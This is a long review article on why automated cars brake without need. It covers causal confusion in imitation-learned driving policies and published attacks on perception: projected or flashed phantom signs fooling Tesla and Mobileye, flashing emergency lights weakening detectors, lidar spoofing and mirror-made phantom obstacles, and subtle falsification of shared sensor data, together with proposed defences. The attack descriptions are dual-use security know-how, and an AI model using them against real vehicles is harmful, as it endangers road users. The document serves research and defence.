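The driving example was only an illustration. The experiments used two simple control tasks (getting a car up a hill and making a simulated one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games. The researchers gave some policies the agent's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out data almost without error. When they acted for themselves, the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra number lowered both the error on held-out data and the score in the game.

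De Haan and colleagues cited an earlier driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it scored 145 for distance driven, compared with 269 for the other policy, and 6.5 for collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so the doubling is a rough estimate.

A policy that receives its past observations can repeat its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a car that keeps moving towards a pedestrian because it was moving a moment ago. The same problem can keep a stationary car stopped.

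### A stopped car that stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found this second form in CARLA and called it the inertia problem. Their agent received a camera image, its own speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Their dataset stores 10 frames a second, so a 30-second wait at a red light gives about 300 frames at zero speed, and the expert presses the throttle only in the last one. A policy that never moves off from zero speed is therefore correct on about 299 of those 300 frames, but it never drives again after its first stop.

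The demonstrations came from a program that knew the position of everything in the simulator and drove around one town. The researchers trained agents on 2 to 100 hours of this driving, then tested them on 25 routes in the same town and 25 in a second town, in familiar and new weather. An episode failed if the agent had a significant collision or ran out of time. These are the results without other traffic, in percent of episodes:

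| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Timeout, 10 hours | Timeout, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Training town, new weather | 98.7 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| New town, training weather | 66.0 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| New town and new weather | 90.7 | 55.3 | 4.0 | 42.0 |

Timeouts in the hardest condition rose from 4 to 42 percent with ten times as much data. A timeout could also mean that the car was slow or lost, so the researchers separately counted episodes in which the agent stood still, without applying the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these episodes also grew with the amount of data. They attribute this to extra hours in one town adding many more ordinary frames but little variety.

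When the town was empty, the larger dataset hurt performance only where both the town and the weather were new. It helped in the new town when the weather was familiar. The result is often summarized as "more data makes it worse", which is too broad.

Red lights, the only reason to stop in an empty town, do not explain the 100-hour agent's long stops. In the new town and weather, the agent crossed on red 78 percent of the time, hardly better than the 82 percent of an older agent that had never seen a demonstration of stopping at a red light.

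Whether an agent stopped needlessly also depended partly on chance in training. Codevilla and colleagues trained two agents on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. In dense traffic, one agent hit other vehicles more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop even when there was no danger.

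### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to remove the misleading input. *TransFuser* (2022) presents an agent that combines camera and lidar, and tests it with and without the car's speed as an input. It also tests a creep rule that drives the car forward at up to 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds after it has stood still for 55 seconds. In the table, the infraction score starts at 1 and falls with every collision or red-light violation.

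| Speed as input | Creep rule | Route completed (%) | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 64.3 | 0.65 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.2 | 0.52 |
| No | No | 78.3 | 0.63 |
| No | Yes | 92.3 | 0.62 |

Removing the speed input helped, but the agent still got stuck often enough that the creep rule added 14 points. The agent received images from only one moment at a time, so it could not work out its speed from earlier ones. *TransFuser* suggests that the imbalance in the data is itself a cause. Perhaps the view from just behind a stationary car is enough to make the agent stay stopped, since the expert was nearly always waiting when the camera recorded that view.

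An agent without a speed input also lacks information it needs. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a CARLA scene in which a parked car pulls out as the ego vehicle approaches. The model had learned to slow down before the parked car moved. If it slowed too early, the simulator delayed the parked car, which put the model in a situation it had never seen in training. Within 6 metres of the parked car, it planned to drive at 36 km/h even though it might already have stopped, because it did not observe its own speed.

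Removing past actions from a policy's inputs may achieve little if another input carries the same information. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that policies often recover their past actions from a sequence of images. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), withholding the last velocity command from a drone policy made it rely on the measured velocity instead. Hiding past motion at random during training is a milder way to keep the policy from depending on it. De Haan and colleagues found that this helped in both control tasks but only one of the three Atari games.

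Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This pushes the visual part of the network to pick up cues such as free space and traffic lights, and it needs no extra labels because the car already records its speed. Some agents still froze, but success in the new town and weather rose from 66 to 90 percent without traffic and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic, it rose only from 54 to 56 percent.

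Another approach is to collect corrections while the agent drives. The best-known version is DAgger, in which the agent and an expert alternate, and the expert supplies the right action for the situations the agent gets into. If the car stops on an empty road, that situation is added to the training data with the label "drive". Tampuu and colleagues object that an expert in the loop is expensive and that the number of ways to fail is unlimited. De Haan and colleagues needed far fewer expert answers with their method, which trains one network to act on any subset of its inputs and then tries different subsets to find the true causes. But the method requires inputs that separate cleanly into factors, and they tested it on control tasks and games, not on driving.

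In a simulator the expert can be a program, which makes corrections easy to obtain, but the program may have information that the agent lacks. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEAD* that common CARLA experts react to road users hidden from the agent's sensors. The agent's training data then shows the car braking for no visible reason, which looks like phantom braking. *LEAD* addresses this by limiting the expert's information, which presumably makes the expert a less capable driver.

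The creep rule gets a stopped car moving again but doesn't fix what made it stop. A car that waits 55 seconds would be a serious obstruction on a real street, much like the stranded Cruise vehicles. Because the car may have stopped for a good reason, *TransFuser* cancels the creep if the lidar detects anything in a small box in front of the car. When the researchers applied this check during normal driving too, the overall score rose from 42.5 to 49.5 on the routes for which they had tuned the box. But on the secret routes of CARLA's official leaderboard, the share of the route completed fell from 74 to 59 percent, apparently because the handwritten check caused needless stops of its own.

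### Slowing down because the plan is an average

An agent can also slow without need when it has learned the right causes but is unsure what will happen next. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared an expert's target speeds with those of a TransFuser agent trained on the expert's driving. The expert used only four speeds (29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h), while the agent's speeds covered the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h.

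In recordings of the expert approaching a green light, the expert kept its speed when the light stayed green and stopped when it changed. Because the agent must output a single set of waypoints, it tends to predict something between these two outcomes, so the car slows for a green light.

Jaeger and colleagues made this averaging explicit in a new agent, TransFuser++. It assigns a probability to each of the four speeds and drives at the weighted average. With a 70 percent chance that 29 km/h is right and a 30 percent chance that 0 is right, the target is

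0.7 × 29 + 0.3 × 0 = 20.3 km/h

If the light stays green, the car didn't need to slow down. Averaging still made the agent safer than using the single most likely speed (29 km/h in this example), reducing collisions with vehicles from 1.25 to 0.83 per kilometre. With ordinary waypoints, the rate was 0.70. In one scene a cyclist cut into the agent's path, and the car stopped in time because it had already slowed down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued for this kind of early, gentle braking, but here it resulted from averaging rather than from deliberate design.

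Explicit probabilities also give the engineer a threshold to adjust, which most end-to-end agents lack. TransFuser++ brakes fully when its confidence that it should stop passes a set value. Lowering that value from 50 to 33 percent cut vehicle collisions from 0.73 to 0.61 per kilometre, but also reduced route completion from 98 to 96 percent. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the lost distance to false braking, although the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. All their driving was below 35 km/h, and the trade-off between collisions and false braking could be different on a motorway, where an unexpected loss of 10 km/h matters more for the car behind.

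### The same shortcut in planners from 2026

Most of these numbers come from agents from 2019 to 2023, which were small by current standards and drove only in simulators, but the shortcut still appears in much newer systems.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, adapted a publicly released planner to a new vehicle by training it further on recordings of human driving. The planner's inputs included the car's current acceleration, which reveals whether the human driver has already started to brake. The researchers changed this input while keeping the camera images fixed, and found that the trained planner slowed down because of the acceleration value, not the scene. This is the same problem as with the dashboard light, here in a planner that a carmaker's research group was preparing for real vehicles. When the planner drives, the acceleration value reflects its own braking,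 so a brief slowdown could in principle sustain itself.

Zhu and colleagues fixed the problem by computing the car's motion from past positions only. They also set the acceleration to zero in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest, making a correct measurement unreliable so that the planner would stop depending on it.

Researchers disagree about what to call the fault. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions an earlier work that attributed it to distribution shift, amplified by feedback from the agent's own actions, rather than causal confusion. The 2026 paper considers the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". It also argues that no amount of data removes the shortcut, because copying the input is an exact solution to the imitation task. That is true when the input shows a light that comes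 on with the brake, but the claim is too strong when the agent copies its past actions, because the previous action is the wrong answer in the frame where the driver first brakes. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* therefore gives more weight in training to the moments when the action changes.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a policy can score competitively using only the car's own motion and the navigation command, without seeing the road. According to *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), earlier tests found planners whose output barely changed when the images were badly corrupted but changed strongly when the speed input changed. Such dependence on speed can also keep a car moving when it should brake, a failure of current models that a later section covers.

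## Projected images and flashing lights in front of car cameras

Imitation-trained planners can brake when nothing is in the way because the recordings they learn from leave out the expert's reasons. Object detectors have a different gap in their training. They learn from pictures of real pedestrians, cars and signs, and those pictures rarely include projected images labeled as something to ignore. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel tested how cars respond to such images.

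*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) defines a phantom as a visual object without physical depth that a driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as real. It can come from a projector or a screen. "Phantom" here refers to the image, not to the braking.

### What the cars did

The team tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3. It also tested the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that shows the driver warnings and speed limits.

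| Image | System | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected onto the road | Tesla, HW 2.5 | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
| Lane lines projected onto the road | Tesla, HW 2.5 | Steered towards the oncoming lane until the driver took over |
| Stop sign shown for half a second in a video advertisement | Tesla, HW 3 | Stopped in the middle of the road |
| Road sign, projected or in a video advertisement | Mobileye 630 | Gave the driver a false notification |

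The slowdown for the projected pedestrian was mild. By the earlier calculation, a following driver who slows the same way 1.5 seconds later loses less than 3 metres of gap. The stop for the false sign was more serious, but *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes it only as sudden and gives neither the starting speed nor the deceleration. The "billboard" in that test was a television in the middle of a closed campus road, almost directly in the car's path. The team did not test a real billboard, which would stand off to the side. Both braking tests were filmed demonstrations, so they show that a Tesla could react this way but not how often it would.

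The team measured how long an image has to last to be detected. The Tesla detected every stop sign that stayed on a test screen for more than 416 milliseconds. For the Mobileye unit, 125 milliseconds was enough, according to WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. The project's web page also gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla's stop at the billboard, but this is probably the Mobileye figure, since the 2021 paper gives 500 milliseconds for that stop.

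### Why a camera system accepts a flat picture

A detector of this kind compares the picture with learned patterns, such as outlines, edges and colours. A good projection of a pedestrian has a pedestrian's outline. The network was not trained to detect that the figure lies flat on the asphalt, because its training data contained no such figures. Shape seems to matter most, at least for the Mobileye unit. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), the unit rejected projected signs with the wrong shape but accepted signs with the wrong colours.

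A detector that processes each frame separately also cannot use earlier frames. A real stop sign grows in the image as the car approaches. A sign flashed in an advertisement appears at full size and then vanishes, but any single frame of it may look normal. Requiring a few consecutive frames, as the three-frame rule from the first section does, would not have filtered out the flashed sign, because 416 milliseconds is about eight frames at 20 frames a second.

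The Tesla braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected the projected pedestrian, which reflects neither radio waves nor sound. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the software acts on the camera image even when the other sensors detect nothing. They had no access to Tesla's code, so this is a guess, but such a policy would be defensible. As the first section argued, even a small probability of a real pedestrian justifies braking, and a clear camera image could keep that probability high enough even if the radar detects nothing. Nassi told WIRED that a system that ignores whatever its other sensors do not confirm "will probably have some accidents".

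Charlie Miller, who was then in charge of vehicle security at Cruise, replied that the attack would not work on most robotaxis because they also carry lidar. His argument is convincing for the projected pedestrian, since lidar would measure an empty road, but less convincing for the stop sign. A real stop sign is also a flat panel, and neither lidar nor radar can detect what a screen displays. To reject a fake one, the car would need other evidence, such as a map of where the real signs stand. The team did not test any vehicle with lidar.

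### Four checks on every sign

The proposed defence, GhostBusters, examines road signs that a detector has already found. It needs only the camera. Four small neural networks each receive different information about the sign:

- **Context:** the surroundings, with the sign itself masked out. A sign belongs on a post and not in the sky or in a tree.
- **Surface:** the sign in full colour. Bricks or leaves that show through it suggest a projection.
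- **Light:** the brightness of the sign. At night a projected sign is usually brighter than a real one.
- **Depth:** how far each part of the picture shifts between frames as the car moves. A real sign shifts differently from the background, while a projection moves together with the wall behind it.

Another network combines their results and classifies the sign as real or fake. The researchers split the task because a single network might rely on brightness alone, much as the imitation-trained driver relied on the dashboard light.

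They trained the system on dashcam pictures of real signs at night and of signs projected onto nine surfaces, and tested it on 5,108 other pictures from the same collections. With the threshold set so that it rejected no real sign, it detected 99.4 percent of the phantoms, compared with 97.6 percent for a single network. Across seven sign detectors, it reduced the average success rate of the attacks from about 90 percent to less than 1 percent. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

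Rejecting no real signs in the test does not rule out an error rate that would matter on the road. Even if all 5,108 test pictures had shown real signs, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 1,700 at 95 percent confidence. A car passes that many signs fairly quickly, and each such error could mean driving through a stop sign. The test pictures also came from the same drives and surfaces as the training pictures, so the results could be worse elsewhere.

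GhostBusters would not have prevented the braking in the first test, because it checks signs and the Tesla braked for a pedestrian. It was trained on projected phantoms, so its accuracy may differ for a sign on a bright, smooth screen. The depth check is least useful for signs, because real signs are also flat. The team also tested eight attacks that exploit full knowledge of the networks, and the combined system withstood them much better than any of its four parts.

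### What the manufacturers answered

The researchers wrote to Tesla and Mobileye between May and October 2019. Mobileye did not accept that there was a fault. On a call that a reporter for Ars Technica's *Signs from above* joined, its executives counted an input as spoofing only if a human would not be expected to recognise it as an attack. In their view, the camera had read a road sign it was shown. Their definition reasonably excludes a large projection that any driver would notice, but it arguably covers a sign that flashes for an eighth of a second in the corner of an advertisement.

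Tesla at first declined to comment because some of the research used an experimental stop-sign function that required changes to the car's configuration. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, the researchers left the stop-sign demonstration out of their first paper for that reason, but said they had done nothing to influence the braking for the pedestrian or the steering towards the oncoming lane. In October 2020, after the billboard test, Tesla wrote to the researchers that Autopilot is meant for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over.

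Some outsiders also thought the danger was overstated. Ars Technica's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot* said the car had mostly responded "pretty reasonably" and noted that the driver took over when it followed the false lane lines. An attentive driver can correct a slow drift like that, but may have too little time to correct sudden braking with a motorcycle close behind, as in the Cruise and Zoox crashes.

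### Flashing lights and lost detections

Light can also cause missed braking without anyone intending it. A camera takes a series of short exposures, so a pulsing lamp may be bright in one frame and dark in the next, a common sensor artefact called flicker. A bright pulse also scatters inside the lens and spreads colour across the picture, an effect called lens flare. Many cameras expose the image row by row, so a lamp that pulses too fast for the human eye to see can leave stripes. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) study how an attacker could use those stripes against sign recognition.

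*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied the lights of emergency vehicles. The work started from 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The group, which includes researchers from Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu, called the effect EpileptiCar in an earlier version of the paper.

An object detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards objects whose score is below a threshold. The researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked Honda Civic with emergency lights on its roof, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four publicly available detectors on the recording. With the lights off, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, they fluctuated, dropping below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, the SSD detector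 scored the car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

The researchers repeated the test with another car's camera, five dashcams and a smartphone, and found similar swings. In recordings of one set of blue lights, the scores of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lights measured the same frequency. This is good evidence that the flashes caused the swings.

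The size of the effect depended heavily on the lights. With the blue set, the detector Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in 90 percent of frames. With a red and blue set, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. The scores varied more in darkness. In recordings from 5 metres away as night fell, the lowest score was 0.95 in full daylight and 0.59 in darkness. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would still have detected the car throughout that test.

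Three public trackers failed to keep track of the car through the dips in the score. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts 0.77 seconds. If the score stays low for half of each cycle, the car goes undetected for about nine frames in a row at 24 frames a second, enough for the tracker in the first section's example to drop a stopped car from its list. Requiring several consecutive detections before braking makes the problem worse, because every dip restarts the count.

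### Camera recordings without a driving car

Feldman and colleagues used the Tesla as a camera and ran other detectors on its recordings, without access to Tesla's own. They did not test how a whole car behaves. They acknowledge that their findings may not explain the 16 crashes. Earlier reports had named driver distraction as a primary cause, and the study does not establish why the radar in the crashed cars did not prevent the collisions.

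A further limitation is that the researchers tested distances of only 3 to 30 metres, with the best average scores at about 10 metres. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop, so on a motorway the detector needs to find the parked vehicle from 60 metres or more, which the experiment did not test.

NHTSA's reply suggests that the problem does affect complete systems. The agency told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency flashing lights in certain circumstances. It did not name the systems or the cause. Tesla answered that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. That reply addresses only the use of such lights by an attacker, not the ordinary case of a police car parked on the hard shoulder.

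### A correction that raises confidence

The proposed correction, Caracetamol, passes each frame through a network that removes the flare, then through a copy of the detector retrained on night pictures with artificial flashes. The original detector still processes the unaltered frame, and the software merges both sets of detections to keep everything the original finds. The researchers tested the flare remover and the retrained detector on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles.

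| Detector | Average score, before → after | Scores above 0.5 (%) | Scores above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 51 → 100 | 24 → 7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 71 → 95 | 28 → 61 |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 47 → 56 | 23 → 21 |

Whether this helps YOLOv3 depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the corrected model never loses the car, but at 0.8 it loses the car more often than before. Faster R-CNN improves at both thresholds. Nearly all of its gain in average score comes from retraining, which alone brings the score to 0.80, compared with 0.81 when the flare remover is added.

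None of the reported measures counts false objects. A detector that is more confident about real cars may also be more confident about reflections. Because Caracetamol merges two sets of detections, a false object in either one can also get through. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) shows that an attacker can use lens flare to make a system detect objects that do not exist. A carmaker would therefore have to measure how much phantom braking the correction adds before using it.

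### No repeat on a current car

A limited search found no published repeat of the 2020 braking tests on a current car, and no test of flashing lights on a carmaker's own detector. Later researchers have instead varied the attack or the defence. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding false road signs in printed advertisements, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes lane lines projected in front of small test cars. Two more systems for detecting phantoms, PhaDe and DeGhost, appeared in 2024.

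The 2020 results are a poor guide to current Teslas because the sensors and software have changed. Newer cars work without radar, so they cannot use it to check whether a projected pedestrian is real. But networks that process video can in principle use movement across many frames, which would make it easier to reject a sign that appears at full size and vanishes half a second later.

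## False obstacles in laser scans and shared sensor data

Charlie Miller expected lidar to protect most robotaxis from projected images, but lidar can also produce false objects. It gives these objects a measured distance, and there is good reason for software to weight that measurement more heavily than a distance inferred from a camera image.

### From a laser pulse to a brake command

A lidar fires a short laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo arrives after a time Δt, the distance to the surface is

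d = c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the surface at 30 metres, and an echo 10 nanoseconds earlier puts it 1.5 metres closer. Pulses in thousands of directions produce a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of measured points.

The formula gives the correct distance only if the light came from the sensor and travelled straight to the surface and back. When the light comes from an attacker's laser or is redirected by a mirror, the software receives a point where there is no surface.

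A few stray laser points do not normally stop a car, because the software must first recognize them as an object. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* how Apollo, the open-source driving system, does this. A filter uses a map to discard points outside the road. The software then divides the ground into a grid and computes eight numbers for each cell, such as the number of points and their greatest height. A neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle.

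The network is the learned part of this chain. Fixed rules then join the cells above 50 percent into clusters, discard weak clusters, draw a box around each remaining cluster and link the boxes from frame to frame. The prediction and planning steps process a false box like any other, so it can lead to a predicted path and a brake command.

### A false car made of 60 points

Cao and colleagues first injected false points in simple shapes such as a wall. Their laser could cover only a narrow angle, and the network never detected an obstacle. They then used their full knowledge of the network to run an optimisation program that found arrangements of points that raised its obstacle probabilities. In tests on 300 frames from a 30-second drive in California, they used 60 false points, the number they could inject reliably, and created a false obstacle just ahead of the car in about 75 percent of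 attempts.

The grid loses most of the height information, and the software merged ordinary reflections from the road surface into the false obstacle, so one obstacle that began as 20 injected points ended up with 283. This helps explain why 60 points could pass for a car, even though a real car can return as many as a thousand. The weakness therefore lay partly in the handwritten code that prepares the network's input.

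The researchers next fed the altered scans to Apollo's own simulation tool, Sim-control. In the first test, a false obstacle appeared in front of a moving car, and the car went from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second, a deceleration of 11.9 m/s², which is too much for ordinary tyres. Sim-control replays recorded sensor data and moves the car exactly as planned, without modelling tyres or brakes. The test therefore shows that Apollo decided to stop, but a real car would have taken longer to stop.

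In the second test, a false obstacle a few metres ahead kept the car stopped at a traffic light after the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default only if it is at least 15 metres away. This rule is sensible for real obstacles, but it meant that a false one could keep the car stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The car would presumably have driven on once the false points disappeared, unlike the imitation-trained agents that stayed stopped on an empty road.

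Later researchers removed some of the attack's limitations. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presents an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector's internals and uses up to 200 false points. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tests whether a camera would expose the false object. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so false points placed in line with a real car were consistent with its image. Apollo detected a nearby obstacle and made an unnecessary emergency stop in a simulator with realistic vehicle physics.

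### Early and late phantoms from a mirror

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) created false obstacles with mirrors rather than an additional laser. A lidar pulse hits a mirror, bounces to a second surface such as a wall, and returns by the same route. The sensor can't detect the bend in the path, so if the mirror is 5 metres away and the wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the software places a point 9 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where the road may be empty. Windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies can reflect light the same way, so these false obstacles can also appear without an attack.

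The researchers tested the effect on a Kia Soul that drove itself with Autoware, another open-source driving system. Its object detector, CenterPoint, is a neural network, but the routine that stops the car for obstacles is rule-based. With a small mirror area, the detector reported an "unknown" object with low confidence. With larger areas, it reported a car, first with 65 and then 74 percent confidence. The planner treats even unknown objects as obstacles, which is reasonable because a fallen mattress might get the same label.

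The car then approached a turn at 8 km/h, with mirrors at the corner set to one of three tilts. At the shallowest tilt, the false obstacle appeared only when the car was well into the turn and within a few metres of the mirrors, and the car stopped abruptly. At the middle tilt, it stopped partway into the turn. At the steepest tilt, the reflection reached the sensor much earlier, and the car stopped well before the junction for no reason visible to other drivers.

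Time to collision explains much of the difference. The next table uses round figures of 2 metres for a late phantom and 10 metres for an early one. It also includes 20 km/h, the upper end of the range that Yahia and colleagues give for automated vehicles approaching a junction.

| Speed | Phantom appears at | Time to collision | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km/h | 2 m | 0.9 s | 1.2 m/s² |
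| 8 km/h | 10 m | 4.5 s | 0.2 m/s² |
| 20 km/h | 2 m | 0.4 s | 7.7 m/s² |
| 20 km/h | 10 m | 1.8 s | 1.5 m/s² |

The predicted collision was less than a second away, so the planner had no time to wait for more evidence. But a car travelling at 8 km/h can stop within 2 metres by braking gently. If the phantom was about that far away, the abrupt stop was a panic response as well as phantom braking, because it would have been too harsh even for a real obstacle. At 20 km/h, stopping in the same distance would require nearly full braking.

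The early stop is harder to excuse because the car has several seconds to slow gently and check whether a camera also detects the object. The early stop gives a driver behind more warning than the late one, but it leaves the car standing where other drivers don't expect it.

The real tests had no following car, so Yahia and colleagues added one in CARLA. They measured where and how often the mirrors produced false points and inserted similar points into the simulated scans. The ego vehicle braked from more than 25 km/h to zero in about a second, and the follower hit it. The same happened in all three mirror arrangements they list. These collisions depend heavily on how the simulated follower was programmed to react. The simulated ego vehicle also ran CARLA's built-in driving agent, whereas the road test used Autoware.

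Mirrors can also hide real objects. In tests with a stationary car, a mirror made a traffic cone vanish from the scan, and Autoware marked the cone's position as free space. The researchers did not test whether a moving car would hit the cone.

### What newer lidars can reject

Most of the early laser experiments used one older lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine models and found that an attacker could draw a chosen shape, such as a car, on only that one. Three features of other lidars got in the way:

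- **Timing randomisation** varies the moment at which each pulse leaves. An attacker who cannot predict it cannot control the distance of the false point, so the shape dissolves into scattered points.
- **Pulse fingerprinting** sends a pair of pulses with a particular interval between them, and the sensor rejects echoes with a different interval.
- **Simultaneous firing** sends out several pulses at once. One false pulse then creates several points at the same distance, which makes detailed shapes impossible.

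Manufacturers introduced the first two mainly to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. To test how well they protect a learned detector, Sato and colleagues added false cars to recorded scans, giving them the errors measured on each lidar. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported any object that overlapped the false car. The results below are for one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five driving datasets.

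| Training data | Success without randomisation (%) | Average success with randomisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100 | 30 |
| Lyft | 100 | 90 |
| nuScenes | 100 | 100 |
| Waymo | 100 | 16 |
| Apollo | 88 | 10 |

Randomisation protected some detectors well and others hardly at all, depending on their training data. The detectors trained on the Lyft and nuScenes data reported a car from as few as ten scattered points. This sensitivity presumably helps them find distant or partly hidden cars, which reduces missed braking, but it also makes them mistake noise for a car. A carmaker therefore can't judge the protection from the lidar's specification alone.

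Fingerprinting at the strength of one current lidar made attacks that add false cars only 3 percent less successful on average. About 100 false points still matched the fingerprint by chance, which was usually enough for a detection. It made attacks that hide a real car 63 percent less successful, because a car that loses 100 points usually has enough left to be detected. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would need more laser energy, which is limited for eye safety.

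Neither feature should help against a mirror, because a mirror returns the sensor's own pulse with the right timing and fingerprint. Yahia and colleagues used an Ouster OS1 lidar, and Sato and colleagues had found timing randomisation in a smaller model of that series. A defence against mirrors has to use other evidence. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera, which detected nothing warmer or cooler than the ground where the lidar had placed a car. They also suggest comparing lidar with ordinary cameras, but warn that a simple comparison would discard real obstacles at night, when the camera may miss them.

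### Laser attacks on moving vehicles

Most earlier laser attacks had targeted stationary sensors or vehicles at walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that placed a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. At about 20 metres, which the paper gives as the braking distance at that speed, the wall consisted of roughly 1,000 points. The test measured only the lidar data, and no driving software controlled the car.

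In a separate test, a small automated vehicle running Autoware approached a false wall at 15 km/h. It stopped in front of the wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. This version of Autoware grouped nearby points into objects by a fixed rule, without a neural network, so a freeze like the one in Apollo does not require a learned detector.

Both tests used an older lidar with a fixed firing pattern. It fires two pulses at a time, which prevents an attacker from faking detailed shapes, but a flat wall needs little detail. Randomising the timing of the pulses would defeat this fake-wall attack, but it does much less against an attack that floods the sensor with light to hide real objects. On a newer lidar with randomised timing, such an attack hid a pedestrian from the detector in at least 96 percent of the measurements at 60 km/h, until the car was 20 metres away. In a low-speed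 test with the older lidar, the Autoware vehicle drove into an inflatable car.

Lidar engineers have made false obstacles harder to create but have not solved the problem of real obstacles being missed. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes existing countermeasures as insufficient to prevent failures such as undetected pedestrians. Its proposed method uses the full recorded light signal because a point cloud flooded by jamming contains too little information to recover the scene.

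### Half a metre in shared data

In the future, cars may share sensor data by radio, so that one car can learn about a pedestrian that only another car can detect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies a version in which cars exchange feature maps, the intermediate output of their neural networks. The receiving car merges these maps with its own and then detects objects. A participant with a valid identity can send false data, so identity checks are not enough to detect it.

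Earlier attacks on shared sensor data inserted or deleted whole vehicles, which other cars' data can contradict. Zhang and colleagues instead altered the shared map so that a real car appeared up to half a metre from its true position. Two overlapping bounding boxes half a metre apart look like ordinary measurement error, and existing defences mostly ignored them.

A sequence of such errors becomes dangerous when later modules process it. For example, a car in the next lane may seem to drift towards the ego vehicle over several consecutive frames. The tracker, which follows fixed equations, then assigns it a sideways speed. If that speed is 1 m/s, a two-second forecast puts the car 2 metres to the side, possibly in the ego vehicle's lane. The predictor, another neural network, therefore forecasts a lane change, and the rule-based cruise control brakes. In tests on recorded scenes, the shifts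 caused a tracker error of about 1.4 metres, which the predictor increased to between 3 and 5 metres.

As in Tesla's 2021 recall and the Zoox crashes, the road user is real, so a check for false objects would not help.

Zhang and colleagues then ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on 12 roads that the ego vehicle otherwise drove without braking. Shifting a neighbouring car towards its lane made it brake needlessly on 9 of them. It lost 11.7 km/h on average within a second, about half its speed. This deceleration of 3.3 m/s² is firm but well short of an emergency stop. In the worst case, the vehicle slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

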